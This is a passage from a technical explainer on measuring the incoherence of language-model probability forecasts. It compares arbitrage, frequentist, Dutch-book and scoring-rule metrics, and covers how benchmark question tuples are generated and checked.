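The 0.001 prevents division by zero when both forecasts are 0% or 100%. The score leaves out σ, so it doesn't depend on the number of runs. Multiplying v by √n converts it to a number of standard deviations.

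Forecasts of 50% for an event and 60% for its negation sum to 110%, a gap of 0.1 from the required total. They score 0.1 / √0.491, or about 0.14, and with 400 runs the gap is 2.9 standard deviations. Forecasts of 89% and 1% sum to 90%, so the gap is the same size, but they score 0.1 / √0.1088, or about 0.30, which is 6.1 standard deviations. Sampling error is smaller near 0% and 100%, so the same gap is harder to attribute to chance.

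Paleka and colleagues derive a similar score for each of the other rules. The score allows for more error when a rule involves more answers. If a forecaster gives 50% to each of two events, 50% to both and 60% to either, the and-or gap is 0.1, but the score is only 0.10 because errors in four answers could have contributed to the gap. In the conditional check, an error in F(P) matters only in proportion to F(Q | P), because the rule multiplies them. The American and Canadian forecasts above score about 0.25. If a rule is an inequality, forecasts that satisfy it score zero, and forecasts that violate it are scored as if the broken limit were an equality.

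### How the two scores compare

The table shows both scores for several negation pairs.

| Forecasts for P and "not P" | Raw gap | Arbitrage metric | Frequentist metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 51% | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.014 |
| 50%, 59% | 0.09 | 0.0082 | 0.128 |
| 50%, 60% | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.143 |
| 60%, 60% | 0.20 | 0.041 | 0.288 |
| 89%, 1% | 0.10 | 0.057 | 0.303 |

The pair 89% and 1% scores worst on both metrics, even though another pair has twice the raw gap. But when the gap rises from 0.01 to 0.10, the frequentist score grows tenfold and the arbitrage score grows a hundredfold. For small violations of negation and paraphrase, the arbitrage score is roughly half the square of the frequentist score.

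The choice of metric matters when an improvement is reported as a percentage. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) scored a small language model, Qwen3-8B, before and after training it to forecast. Its average violation of the consequence check fell by 67% on the arbitrage metric but only 39% on the frequentist metric. On the paraphrase check, the falls were 33% and 17%. The arbitrage falls are close to what squaring the frequentist scores would produce. If every frequentist score fell by 39%, to 0.61 of its old value, its square would fall by 63%, so the larger percentage isn't evidence of a larger improvement. Over all the checks, the paper reports a 15% reduction on one metric and 4% on the other.

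### Where to draw the line

Paleka and colleagues count a tuple as a violation if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01, or one cent. They say that choosing some threshold is unavoidable, and they chose this one to match a forecaster whose probabilities for the two parties in an election add up to 110%.

The frequentist threshold depends on an assumed number of runs, though it looks more scientific. Paleka and colleagues set σ to 0.05, which corresponds to 400 runs, and allow 2.58 standard deviations, the range that contains 99% of random errors. The threshold is 2.58 × 0.05, or 0.129, so forecasts of 50% and 59%, which score 0.128, just pass. They chose 400 to make the two metrics agree on simple examples, not as an estimate of anything about language models. The 99% means only that the imaginary forecaster would fail an equality check about one time in a hundred. With 100 runs instead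 of 400, it would fail about one time in five at the same threshold, without any flaw in its reasoning.

The two thresholds agree less well on complicated checks. On questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold, OpenAI's o1-mini violated the negation check in 58% of tuples by the arbitrage threshold and 61% by the frequentist one. On the expected evidence check, the figures were 47% and 69%. A violation rate therefore means little without the metric and threshold used to calculate it.

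Conditional questions may explain part of the difference. When a condition fails, the trader's bet on the conditional question is void, which limits the profit from an error in that forecast. The frequentist metric doesn't adjust for how rarely the condition holds. If P has a 10% chance, only about 40 of 400 simulated futures contain P, and a forecast of Q given P based on those 40 would have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points. The metric instead uses 2.5 points, as if all 400 simulated futures contained P. Conditional questions can't explain the whole difference, because the "but" check has none and its figures still differed, at 60% and 79%.

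### Are the errors independent?

The assumption of independent errors is hard to defend for a language model. Even the imaginary forecaster would violate it if it used the same 400 simulated futures for every question. Its forecasts would then all be counts from one set of futures, so their errors would cancel. The forecasts would always be coherent, and even a tiny gap would show that something had gone wrong.

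A language model could also make the same mistake on every question. Suppose a bias towards "yes" adds five percentage points to each of its answers. For an event with a 50% chance, it would give 55% to both the event and its opposite. The negation check adds these two errors together, giving a score of 0.142, which is a violation. The model would still pass every paraphrase check, because it would give 55% to each paraphrase and the check subtracts one error from the other.

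Random variation between runs also causes violations. A model whose answers to the same question vary by ten points will fail many checks for that reason alone. Paleka and colleagues stress that σ only sets how strict the test is, and they leave estimating a particular forecaster's actual noise, and testing against it, to future work. Until someone does this, a count of violations will include both those caused by noise and those caused by contradictory forecasts.

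### How much depends on the logarithm?

The arbitrage metric would be very different with another scoring rule. Paleka and colleagues' definition works for any proper scoring rule, including the quadratic rule behind the Brier score. Under that rule, the trader reconciles forecasts for two paraphrases at their plain average, which matches the correspondence between scoring rules and averaging methods in *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024). The same steps as before give a guaranteed profit in a negation check of half the square of the raw gap. This profit is 0.005 both for forecasts of 50% and 60% and for forecasts of 89% and 1%.

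So the logarithm, not betting by itself, makes the second pair worse. Yuan and colleagues measure violations of the negation and partition rules by squared error, under which the two pairs would score the same.

There are still reasons to prefer the logarithm. Hanson proved that, with three or more possible outcomes, only the logarithmic rule lets a trader bet on event A given event B without changing the price of B. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* also cites evidence that averaging forecasts on a logarithmic scale often works better than plain averaging. The frequentist metric also penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, though it uses no logarithm. The best choice depends on what the forecasts are for. The difference between 1% and 11% matters a great deal to someone pricing insurance against a rare disaster, but someone who will act only if an event is more likely than not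 has more use for a test that catches errors around 50%.

The logarithm's sensitivity becomes a problem near 0% and 100%. A model that gives 0% to one wording of a question and 1% to another has a guaranteed loss of just over one cent, so it fails the arbitrage threshold. But it may only have rounded 0.4% down and 0.6% up. The same pair passes the frequentist test, with a score of 0.096.

A few contradictory forecasts near 0% or 100% can also dominate a model's average score over hundreds of tuples. A forecaster that gives 0.1% to both an event and its opposite has an arbitrage score of about 5.5, more than 500 times the score for 50% and 60%. If it gives 0% to both, the formula makes the profit infinite. High scores are reasonable for such bad answers, but reporting the share of tuples above the threshold alongside the average, as Paleka and colleagues do, helps to show whether a high average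 comes from many moderate contradictions or a few extreme ones.

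## How is the incoherence of a whole set of forecasts measured?

Suppose exactly one of three candidates must win an election, and a forecaster gives each a 40% chance. The three forecasts are incoherent because they add up to 120%. A tester who checks only pairs will miss this, because any two of the forecasts are coherent if the third candidate has a 20% chance.

A partition check would catch this error, but only if the tester thought to run one, and nobody can list every rule in advance when there are many related questions. Andrews and Sarkar instead treat the forecasts as prices and calculate the largest profit a bettor could guarantee against the whole set, which doesn't require choosing any rules.

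### The best set of bets

The calculation starts with a list of atoms, the most specific outcomes that the questions can distinguish. The election has three atoms, one for each possible winner. The incidence matrix has a row for each event and a column for each atom, with a 1 where the event happens in that atom and a 0 elsewhere.

Here is the matrix for the stock-return forecasts described earlier, in which a model's answer for a wide range of returns didn't match its answers for the two halves of that range.

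| Event | Atom: −1 to 0 | Atom: 0 to 1 | Atom: any other return | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Return from −1 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4000 |
| Return from 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3833 |
| Return from −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8167 |

Let p_i be the forecast for event i, M_ij the entry for event i in atom j, and b_i the number of $1 tickets the bettor buys on event i. A negative b_i means the bettor sells tickets. Each ticket costs p_i and pays $1 if the event happens, so the bettor's profit in atom j is:

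sum over events i of b_i × (M_ij − p_i)

The Dutch-book profit L is the largest amount the bettor can be sure of making in every atom:

L = max over b (min over atoms j (sum over i of b_i × (M_ij − p_i))), where the sum of all |b_i| is at most 1

The limit on b counts both tickets bought and tickets sold, so L is a profit per ticket. Finding L is a linear program, a problem of maximising a linear quantity subject to linear limits. The bettor looks for the highest number t such that the profit in every atom is at least t. Standard software solves linear programs exactly.

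In the election example, the bettor sells the forecaster a third of a ticket on each candidate. The bettor collects 40 cents and pays out 33.3 cents whoever wins, so L is 0.2/3, or about 0.067. In the stock example, the bettor buys a third of a ticket on each narrow range, for 26.11 cents together, and sells a third of a ticket on the wide range for 27.22 cents. The payouts cancel in every atom, so L is about 0.0111. The best set of bets doesn't use the model's forecasts for other ranges.

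### Why the profit is also a distance

No set of bets that trades one ticket in total can guarantee more than 6.7 cents in the election. To see why, compare the forecasts with a coherent set that gives each candidate one chance in three. If the candidates are equally likely to win, every bet at the coherent prices breaks even on average. The forecaster's prices differ from these by 6.7 cents per ticket, so a bettor who trades one ticket in total gains at most 6.7 cents on average, and a guaranteed profit can't be larger than the average profit.

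The same reasoning works for any forecasts and any coherent set, so the bettor can't guarantee a profit greater than the largest difference between the two. Andrews and Sarkar prove in three steps that the guaranteed profit equals this difference for the nearest coherent set.

1. Let π be a probability distribution over the atoms, and let q_i be the probability it gives to event i. The bettor's average profit under π is the sum of b_i × (q_i − p_i). An average can't be lower than the worst case, and it equals the worst case when π puts all its weight on the worst atom. So L is the maximum over b of the minimum over π of this average.
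2. The average profit is linear in b for a fixed π and linear in π for a fixed b, and both sets of choices are closed, bounded and convex. Under these conditions, the minimax theorem says that the order of the maximum and the minimum doesn't matter. L is therefore also the minimum over π of the maximum over b.
3. The bettor now chooses bets after seeing π. A ticket on event i gains |q_i − p_i| on average if the bettor trades it in the right direction, so the bettor puts the whole stake on the event with the largest difference.

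The result is:

L = min over coherent sets q (max over events i of |q_i − p_i|)

The Dutch-book profit thus equals the smallest correction that would make the forecasts coherent, where the size of a correction is the largest change to any single forecast. The stock forecasts become coherent at 41.11%, 39.44% and 80.56%, each a change of 1.11 points.

Andrews and Sarkar asked for probabilities to four decimal places. Rounding moves each forecast by at most 0.00005, so by this formula, rounding a coherent set can't create a Dutch-book profit above 0.00005.

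### What counts as the size of a bet?

Limiting a bettor to one ticket in total is one way to stop them from making unlimited profits by betting more. *Two Measures of Incoherence* (Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane, 1998) instead divides the sure loss by the money one side would have to put in escrow to cover its bets. Their 2002 paper, *Measures of incoherence*, compares three ways of measuring a single bet and two ways of combining several.

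If the forecaster buys a $1 ticket for 40 cents, it can lose 40 cents and the bettor can lose 60. The size of the bet could be either of these amounts, or one ticket. For several bets, the total size could be the sum of the individual sizes or the largest one. Combining these three definitions of size with the two ways of totaling them gives six measures of incoherence. The forecaster in the three-candidate election loses 20 cents if it buys one ticket on each candidate, and its score for that loss varies widely across the six measures.

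| Size of one bet | Loss divided by the sum | Loss divided by the largest bet |
|---|---|---|
| The most the forecaster can lose: 40 cents | 0.167 | 0.500 |
| The most the bettor can lose: 60 cents | 0.111 | 0.333 |
| One ticket | 0.067 | 0.200 |

The Dutch-book profit is the 0.067 in the bottom row. Schervish and colleagues had no practical interpretation for counting tickets, though they thought it might have the best mathematical properties. The duality proof lets us interpret it as a distance instead of a deposit. The proof also explains the 0.200 beside the 0.067. If the limit applies to each bet separately, the bettor in the third step puts a full stake on every event, so the profit is the sum of all the corrections instead of the largest one.

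Measures based on escrow can jump when a forecast changes only slightly. If a forecaster gives a 1% chance to something impossible, it pays one cent for a ticket that can't win and loses the whole cent. Its loss divided by its own escrow is then 1, the same as for a 90% forecast. If it lowers its forecast to 0%, the score drops to 0. Dividing the loss by the number of tickets is more sensible, since it gives 0.01 for the 1% forecast, 0.9 for 90% and 0 for 0%.

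Schervish and colleagues used these measures, which weren't designed for machines, on statisticians who always test a hypothesis at the 5% significance level, however noisy the data. In one of their examples, this habit makes sense only if the hypothesis has a 76% chance of being true when the noise has a standard deviation of 1, and a 67% chance when it has a standard deviation of 2. The noise in a measurement has no bearing on whether the hypothesis is true, so the two chances should be equal. The largest sure loss from this inconsistency is 8.3% of the statistician's escrow.

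### Every incoherent set has a coherent rival that scores better

A forecaster that never bets may not care about Dutch books. But incoherence also costs it accuracy, whatever happens. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, add up a forecaster's scores over all the events, call the total its penalty, and prove two things:

- If a set of forecasts is incoherent, some coherent set has a strictly lower penalty in every possible outcome.
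- If a set of forecasts is coherent, no other set has a penalty at least as low in every possible outcome.

The theorem holds for any continuous proper scoring rule. De Finetti had already studied the case of the Brier score.

In the paper's example, event E can't happen without event F, but a forecaster gives E a 95% chance and F a 55% chance. Predd and colleagues compare these forecasts with a coherent pair, 60% for E and 90% for F. The table also shows the coherent pair nearest to the original forecasts, 75% for both events, and the total squared error for each pair.

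| Outcome | 95% and 55% (incoherent) | 75% and 75% | 60% and 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both happen | 0.205 | 0.125 | 0.170 |
| Only F happens | 1.105 | 0.625 | 0.370 |
| Neither happens | 1.205 | 1.125 | 1.170 |

Both coherent pairs beat the incoherent one in every row and, as the second part of the theorem requires, neither beats the other in every row.

The proof for the Brier score is geometric. It treats a set of forecasts as a point with one coordinate for each event, and each possible outcome as a point with a 1 for every event that happens and a 0 for every event that doesn't. The penalty is the squared distance from the forecast to the outcome. De Finetti showed that the coherent sets of forecasts are exactly the weighted averages of the outcome points, so they fill a shape with outcomes at its corners. In the example, the shape is a triangle with corners at (1, 1), (0, 1) and (0,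 0).

Let f be an incoherent set of forecasts, which lies outside the solid, and let g be the nearest point of the solid. Take any corner v other than g itself. The angle at g between the line to f and the line to v must be at least 90 degrees. If it were smaller, a short step from g towards v would stay inside the solid and come closer to f, but g is already the closest point. With an angle of at least 90 degrees, Pythagoras's theorem becomes an inequality:

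(distance from f to v)² ≥ (distance from f to g)² + (distance from g to v)²

If g is the corner v, the two sides are equal. So in every outcome, g's penalty is lower than f's by at least the squared distance between them. In the example, that squared distance is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08, and the penalty for the pair at 75% is lower by 0.08, 0.48 and 0.08 in the three outcomes.

Other scoring rules need a different measure of distance. *How to Quantify the Coherence of a Set of Beliefs* (Hess and Levine, 2024) defines the distance from p to q as the extra penalty a forecaster should expect for reporting p when the true probabilities are q. The incoherence of p is the smallest distance from p to any coherent set of forecasts. If that distance is finite, there is exactly one nearest set, and switching to it improves the score by at least that distance in every outcome. No switch can guarantee a larger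 improvement, because if the nearest set were the true probabilities, no forecasts could improve on p by more than that distance on average. With the logarithmic score, this measure extends the arbitrage metric from one tuple to a whole set.

The theorem guarantees a better total score, but the scores on individual questions can get worse. If both events happen in the example, moving E from 95% to 75% worsens the score on E, but the score on F improves by more. Reducing incoherence also doesn't always improve accuracy. *Graded Incoherence for Accuracy-Firsters* (De Bona and Staffel, 2017) shows that the two aims are compatible but not equivalent, although certain ways of reducing incoherence always improve accuracy.

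In the three-candidate election, if the forecaster lowers each 40% to 37%, it moves straight towards the nearest coherent set, and its penalty falls from 0.680 to 0.671 whoever wins. If it instead switches to 90%, 10% and 5%, the total falls further, from 120% to 105%, but its penalty rises to 1.62 if the second candidate wins.

### Which errors count for more?

The table compares four measures on six sets of forecasts. The first is the Dutch-book profit. The second is the smallest total correction, which comes from the version that limits each bet separately. The last two are the smallest distances for the Brier and logarithmic scores, summed over the questions.

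| Forecasts | Dutch-book profit | Total correction | Squared distance | Logarithmic distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three candidates at 40% each | 0.067 | 0.20 | 0.013 | 0.028 |
| Two separate elections like this | 0.067 | 0.40 | 0.027 | 0.057 |
| One such election, plus 80% for "A or B wins" | 0.100 | 0.20 | 0.024 | 0.056 |
| 52% for a strict threshold, 48% for a looser one | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.0008 | 0.0016 |
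| 5% for a strict threshold, 1% for a looser one | 0.020 | 0.04 | 0.0008 | 0.016 |
| 100 cardinals whose chances add up to 97.5% | 0.00025 | 0.025 | 0.000006 | 0.0003 |

Repeating the same mistake in a second election doubles every measure except the Dutch-book profit. A bettor who can trade only one ticket gains nothing by splitting it between two equally good opportunities, and if one contradiction is worse than another, the bettor ignores the milder one. Schervish and colleagues give an example with three exclusive outcomes at 10%, 80% and 70%. Trading tickets on all three makes 60 cents, or 20 cents per ticket, but trading only the last two makes 50 cents, or 25 cents per ticket. The Dutch-book profit can therefore be the same whether a forecaster has one bad contradiction or fifty. To find out how widespread the problem is, a tester can use one of the other measures, or divide the questions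 into groups and average the profits.

Adding a question can't lower any of the four measures, because the old contradictions are still there. It can raise them even if the new answer looks reasonable. An 80% chance that "A or B wins" agrees with the forecasts of 40% each for A and B. But the 80% and the 40% for C add up to 120% on only two tickets, so the Dutch-book profit rises from 0.067 to 0.100. An answer of 60% would have left the profit at 0.067. Scores are therefore comparable only between forecasters that answered the same questions. Andrews and Sarkar caution that their measure depends on the events in the set.

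For a given shortfall, the profit per ticket shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. The cardinals' chances fall short of 100% by 2.5 points, but the bettor has to buy 100 tickets to exploit this, so the profit is only 0.00025 per ticket. The same shortfall in a two-party race would give 0.0125, fifty times as much. A low Dutch-book profit on a question with many possible answers may therefore only mean that the error is divided among many tickets.

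Only the logarithmic distance gives a larger score to the same gap when the probabilities are small, as the arbitrage metric does for a single rule. The two threshold errors, 5% and 1% in one case and 52% and 48% in the other, both have a gap of four points. The other measures score them the same, but the logarithmic distance is about ten times as large for the first.

Hess and Levine also study the logarithmic distance with the roles of the two sets reversed. This version suits forecasts that come from counting, like those of the imaginary forecaster behind the frequentist metric. Suppose each forecast is the share of independent trials in which an event happened. If each term in the reversed distance is weighted by its number of trials, the closest coherent set is the one that makes the observed counts most likely. For equally informed forecasts of a single event, the closest coherent forecast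 is their plain average instead of their log-odds average.

The choice of measure also matters to anyone who wants to replace the forecasts with the nearest coherent set. By the Dutch-book measure there can be many nearest sets, and some of them score worse than the original. In the third row of the table, one such set gives A 30%, B 40%, C 30% and "A or B" 70%. It moves no forecast by more than ten points, the smallest maximum possible, yet if A wins, the total squared error rises from 0.72 to 0.83. The nearest set by squared distance gives A and B 36% each, C 28% and "A or B" 72%, and it beats the original by 0.024 whoever wins. The linear program detects incoherence well, but only the distances derived from scoring rules guarantee that the nearest coherent set will score better.

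### From forecasts to choices

The main advantage of the linear program over a list of checks is that it detects every incoherence in the answers it is given. Andrews (2026), in *Revealed Rationality*, attributes this to de Finetti's result being a representation theorem, a theorem stating that behaviour obeys certain conditions if and only if some well-defined objective or belief could have produced it. A forecaster with a Dutch-book profit of zero therefore passes every other coherence test on the same answers.

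Such a complete measure can take a lot of computation. The time needed grows only as a polynomial in the number of events and atoms, but the number of atoms can itself grow very quickly. Twenty yes-or-no questions can have more than a million combinations of answers. Andrews and Sarkar limit the number of atoms by sorting each day's return into four ranges, so four days have only 256.

Andrews proposes similar tests for choices, based on two other theorems. The first, by the economist Sydney Afriat, is about spending. Suppose a model has $10 to spend on apples and bread. When apples cost $1 and bread $2, it buys two apples and four loaves. When the prices are reversed, it buys four apples and two loaves. Each time, it could have bought the other basket for $8, so its choices imply that it prefers each basket to the other. The size of this contradiction is the share of the budget we would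 have to disregard to remove it, which here is 20%. Afriat proved that if a model's choices contain no such contradiction, either directly or through a chain of baskets, some sensible set of preferences explains them all.

The second theorem, from Echenique and Saito (2015), covers beliefs and preferences together. The model divides a budget between securities that each pay out in a different state of the world, such as rain or sunshine. The theorem gives the exact condition under which one probability distribution and one attitude to risk could explain all the model's purchases. This matters because a model might give coherent probabilities and coherent preferences when asked for each separately, but still not act on those probabilities when it has to choose.

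All three tests assume that the answers come from a single agent. Andrews therefore suggests giving the model a fixed role for each batch of questions, since it is unclear whether its answers as an economist should agree with its answers as a gambler. He expects contradictions between different wordings of the same problem to count as violations. As of August 2026, he knew of no study that tested a language model's choices against Echenique and Saito's condition.

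## How are sets of logically related questions produced and checked?

A coherence score is valid only if the questions have the logical relation being tested. A badly written set can make a coherent forecaster look incoherent. Researchers need thousands of related questions, so they usually have language models write them. Paleka and colleagues use GPT-4o to combine ordinary forecasting questions into tuples and then to check the results.

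### Where the base questions come from

Each question has a title, a body that sets out what counts as yes or no, and a resolution date. Paleka and colleagues collected base questions in three ways.

Over 500 questions came from Metaculus and Manifold, and all of them were due to resolve, and did resolve, between 1 May and 15 August 2024. GPT-4o discarded questions whose title and body didn't match, whose criteria were vague, or that weren't about real events. This left 242 questions, fewer than half of the original set.

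The researchers made a larger set from news articles. GPT-4o classified 744 of 1,019 articles as suitable and drafted 832 questions from them, of which 221 remained after checking and rewriting. The answer to most questions made from news articles is yes, so GPT-4o changed one or two details in each question to balance the set, which produced 4,763 questions. For example, it turned a question about a Tesla software upgrade in China into one about a Ford upgrade in the United States. A model with internet access then looked up the answers. The researchers kept the 2,621 questions with a usable answer and used 1,000 of them.

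Writing new questions by changing the details of an existing one also copies its mistakes. One of the paper's examples asks whether India will report a "successful" winter crop of wheat and rapeseed. The question's body first describes success as yields at or above the five-year average, then defines it as production at least 5% above that average. A harvest 2% above average could therefore count as either yes or no. The version about Pakistan has the same two definitions.

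GPT-4o invented the events for the long-range questions. The researchers gave it six sample questions, a category and tags such as "Brazil" or "NBA", and it wrote the titles. A program removed near-duplicates, then GPT-4o added the bodies and dates. The researchers also reviewed some questions by hand to improve the instructions for checking them. One reviewer objected that a question about facial recognition in Britain didn't specify which news organisations could confirm the answer.

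### Turning questions into tuples

To make a tuple, GPT-4o writes a title and body for each new question, and a program sets the resolution date, for instance by taking the later of the two original dates. The forecaster sees each question separately, so a combined question has to repeat every relevant detail of the originals. "Will P happen or will Q happen?" sounds like a request to choose between P and Q, so the instructions recommend asking whether either of two listed events will occur.

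Paleka and colleagues found that writing correct criteria for a combined question was difficult and that only the newest models could do it. They avoided pasting in both original questions and stating how to combine them because they worried that the unnatural format would change models' answers.

The paper lists only the question titles in its sample tuples, but it gives full criteria for some base questions. The table below shows one of these questions, slightly shortened, with a negation added for illustration.

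| | P | Not P |
|---|---|---|
| Title | Will Switzerland hold a national referendum on joining the EU before 2028? | Will Switzerland reach 2028 without a national referendum on joining the EU? |
| Yes if | Between 1 October 2024 and 1 January 2028, Switzerland holds a referendum on joining, with official government approval and publicly announced results. | No referendum in that period meets all of these conditions. |
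| No if | No referendum in that period meets all of these conditions. | At least one referendum does. |

The negation has to reverse the whole set of conditions. Asking whether Swiss voters will reject EU membership in a referendum before 2028 would not do this, because if Switzerland never holds a vote, the answer to both that question and the original is no. A forecaster could coherently give a 2% chance of a vote and a 1.5% chance of a vote that ends in rejection, but its two forecasts would add up to 3.5% instead of 100%.

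### Choosing which questions to combine

A negation check needs only one base question, but most other checks need two or three. Pairing questions at random often produces absurd combinations. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question about SpaceX's valuation in 2030, conditional on Sri Lanka's rice production growing 40% by 2040.

To avoid pairing unrelated questions, GPT-4o rated 2,000 candidate combinations from 0 to 10, and the 200 best were kept for each check. Some sets have 300 tuples per check, so the cut-off must have varied. Before rating a pair, GPT-4o had to suggest why someone might care about the combination. The instructions give Donald Trump's election and high economic growth as a pair worth combining, because one might affect the other, and his election and a new deadlift record as a pair that isn't.

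A forecaster's contradiction about an unrelated pair of events is real, but the strange question may have confused the forecaster, and few users would ask it. Unrelated pairs can also be too easy, because a forecaster can pass by treating the events as independent and multiplying their probabilities. The filter still let through some weakly related pairs, such as control of the House of Representatives and the revenue of the global space industry.

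Paleka and colleagues also sketch a version that starts from a single question and builds tuples of related questions around it. Each starting question then gets its own coherence score, which researchers could compare with the accuracy of the forecast once the question resolves.

### Checking the logic

Paleka and colleagues write the tuples, then have GPT-4o reject any that don't have the intended relation. For the consequence check, the instructions include several worked examples. In one, the first question is whether at least half of the world's population will live in Asia by 2050, and the second is whether Asia will have at least 3 billion residents. GPT-4o should reject this pair because the second doesn't follow from the first if the world's population falls below 6 billion. It should also reject pairs of statements that mean the same thing, because those belong in a paraphrase check.

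Even the instructions contain a doubtful example, in which "a computer can receive emails" implies "a computer is connected to the internet". A computer on a closed office network can receive emails from colleagues without an internet connection.

Paleka and colleagues estimate that fewer than 5% of the looked-up answers were wrong, but they don't report how often the logic of the tuples was wrong. GPT-4o both wrote and checked the tuples, so it may have missed some errors by misreading a question the same way twice. Forecasters based on GPT-4o might also have an advantage if they interpret ambiguous questions the same way GPT-4o did when writing them.

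Yuan and colleagues started with 1,587 test questions from ForecastBench and had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 write related ones: an opposite, a series with stricter or looser thresholds, and a set of alternatives that, together with the original, cover every possible outcome without overlap. Each original and its related questions formed a cluster of about seven on average. A language model judged each group, and the researchers then checked the logic of 50 approved groups of each kind by hand.

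| Kind of group | Candidates | Approved | Reviewed by hand | Errors found | Upper bound on error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposites | 1,581 | 1,580 | 50 | 0 | 5.82% |
| Threshold chains | 1,587 | 1,562 | 50 | 0 | 5.82% |
| Partitions | 404 | 369 | 50 | 0 | 5.82% |

The 50 groups checked had no errors, but the rest may still have some. If a share p of the approved groups were faulty, the chance of drawing 50 good ones would be (1 − p)^50. This chance is 5% when p is 5.82%, and lower for any higher error rate. For the opposites, an error rate of 5.82% would mean about 90 faulty pairs among the 1,580, so the check can't rule out that many at the 5% level.

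Pooling all 150 reviewed groups lowers the bound to 1.98%, but this assumes the three kinds are equally common, and partitions make up only about a tenth of the approved groups. Partitions also seem to be the hardest to write, since the judge rejected 9% of them but only one pair of opposites. For partitions alone, 5.82% is the safer bound.

### The 2028 benchmark

Paleka and colleagues used their method to build a benchmark of long-range questions. It has 900 base questions about events before 1 January 2028, combined into 300 tuples for each of the ten checks, or 3,000 in total. They had GPT-4o write the questions as if it were 1 October 2024, so that it wouldn't ask about things that had already happened by then.

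Some of the questions are hard to interpret. One asks whether Australia's GDP will grow by at least 3% a year for three consecutive years between October 2024 and January 2028, according to official annual figures. Only three full calendar years fit in that period, and the figure for 2027 can't be available on the first day of 2028. A forecaster might answer close to 0% for this reason alone, or might ignore the publication date and consider only the economy. If it interprets the original question one way and the negation the other way, it will seem to contradict itself.

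Paleka and colleagues point out that a model can't learn the answers by accidentally training on the published questions, because there are no answers yet. But a developer could train a model to give coherent forecasts on these questions, so they suggest that a future benchmark keep some questions secret. They describe the current benchmark as a working prototype.

The benchmark will also change as events happen. Once the result of the November 2026 midterms is known, a forecaster should give it a probability of 100%. The expected evidence check in the tuple about the space industry will then only compare the forecast for the industry with the forecast given that result, which makes it a paraphrase check.

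### Questions with known logic

Andrews and Sarkar don't need to check a language model's logic because they generate their questions from a template. They divide a stock's daily return, measured in standard deviations, into four ranges (below −1, from −1 to 0, from 0 to 1, and 1 or above), so every return falls in exactly one.

Four ranges can form 16 events, or 14 without the impossible event, which contains no range, and the certain event, which contains all four. The template asks whether the return "falls in" or "does not fall in" a range, and a program can work out every logical relation between the events from the ranges in each one. For two stocks, the researchers ask the 14 questions about each stock and add 16 about combinations, such as both returns being below −1.

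A stock might also have no return, for instance because the exchange has removed it, and this matters more over long periods. When Andrews and Sarkar ask about a single day two, five or ten years ahead, they tell the model to assume that the stock is still listed and has a valid return that day. The four ranges then cover every outcome the model should consider.

All these questions are about stock returns, and Andrews and Sarkar caution that their results may not apply to other subjects. A template can't easily produce questions about wars, laws or scientific discoveries, so researchers still depend on a person or a model to write those questions correctly.

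### When the question is at fault

Suppose a tester asks whether a president will win re-election and whether the main challenger will win, and treats the second question as the negation of the first. There is a 2% chance that neither wins because the authorities cancel the vote. A forecaster accounts for this by giving the president 97.9% and the challenger 0.1%.

The two forecasts add up to 98%. Their arbitrage score is 0.013, above the threshold of 0.01, and their frequentist score is 0.133, above the threshold of 0.129, so the tester records a violation on both metrics. But there is no Dutch book, because a bettor who buys a ticket on each candidate pays 98 cents and could still lose it all. According to the forecaster, the bettor has a 98% chance of gaining 2 cents and a 2% chance of losing 98 cents, so the average profit is zero. If the tester had asked whether the president would fail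 to win re-election, the forecaster would have answered 2.1%, and the total would have been 100%.

In a close race, the same mistake could go unnoticed. Forecasts of 50% and 48% score only 0.0004 and 0.028, so they pass both tests. The apparent Dutch-book profit is 0.01 in both races, about five times the average that Andrews and Sarkar found for their most coherent model. A faulty question can also hide a real error. A forecaster that gives the candidates 52% and 48% passes, even if it also gives a 2% chance that the vote won't take place, which brings the total to 102%.

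Deadlines cause similar problems. Paleka and colleagues reproduce a Metaculus question about SpaceX landing people on Mars. The title specifies a landing before 2030, but the body accepts one up to 31 December 2030. If a model writes the negation from the title alone, a first landing in 2030 makes both answers yes. A forecaster that gives a 3% chance of a first landing before 2030 and a 3% chance of one during 2030 will correctly answer 6% to the original question and 97% to the negation, which add up to 103%.

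A combined question can also omit one of the original deadlines. Suppose one question is whether an American law will pass before 2026 and another is whether a Canadian policy will be adopted before 2028, but the combined question is whether both will happen before 2028. If the law is likely to pass in 2027, the combined question can have a higher probability than the first. The forecaster would then break the "and" rule without making an error.

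Many base questions end by saying that they resolve as no if the event doesn't happen. If a conditional question keeps that sentence, a failed condition may count as no instead of void. For example, a forecaster might give an American law a 60% chance of passing, a Canadian policy a 50% chance if the law passes, and both a 30% chance. If a failed condition counts as no, the conditional question resolves yes only when both events happen, so the forecaster should answer it with 30% instead of 50%. The test then multiplies 60% by 30%, gets 18%, and compares this with the forecaster's 30% for both. The arbitrage score is 0.020, twice the threshold, although every forecast is correct for the question as written.

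These faults matter more for forecasters that rarely contradict themselves. If 5% of the tuples in a set were faulty, they could easily outnumber the real errors of a model that contradicts itself in 2% of cases, but they could account for only a small part of the violations by a model that fails half the tuples.

Outcomes can expose some faulty questions, but only after the questions resolve. If an event and its supposed opposite both resolve as no, the pair was never a true negation. If that result has a 2% chance, it would expose only about one in fifty such pairs.

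## How incoherent have language-model forecasters been, from 2023 to 2026?

Researchers have found incoherent forecasts in every generation of language models they have tested since 2023. In the largest comparison, which covered fifteen models, the worst average incoherence score was almost a hundred times the best. Each study used different questions and a different measure, so it is hard to tell whether models have improved over time.

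### Early tests and the human pattern

In 2023, Fluri and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 and described both as "very inconsistent" forecasters. The models failed simple checks such as negation, and when asked to predict a sporting record in successive years, they sometimes predicted that it would get worse, which is impossible. Fluri and colleagues concluded that such failures made all the models' forecasts untrustworthy. That is too strong as a general rule, because a slightly incoherent forecaster can still be the better of two forecasters, as in the example of the 100 cardinals. But the conclusion was reasonable for these models, which were probably worse than people at forecasting.

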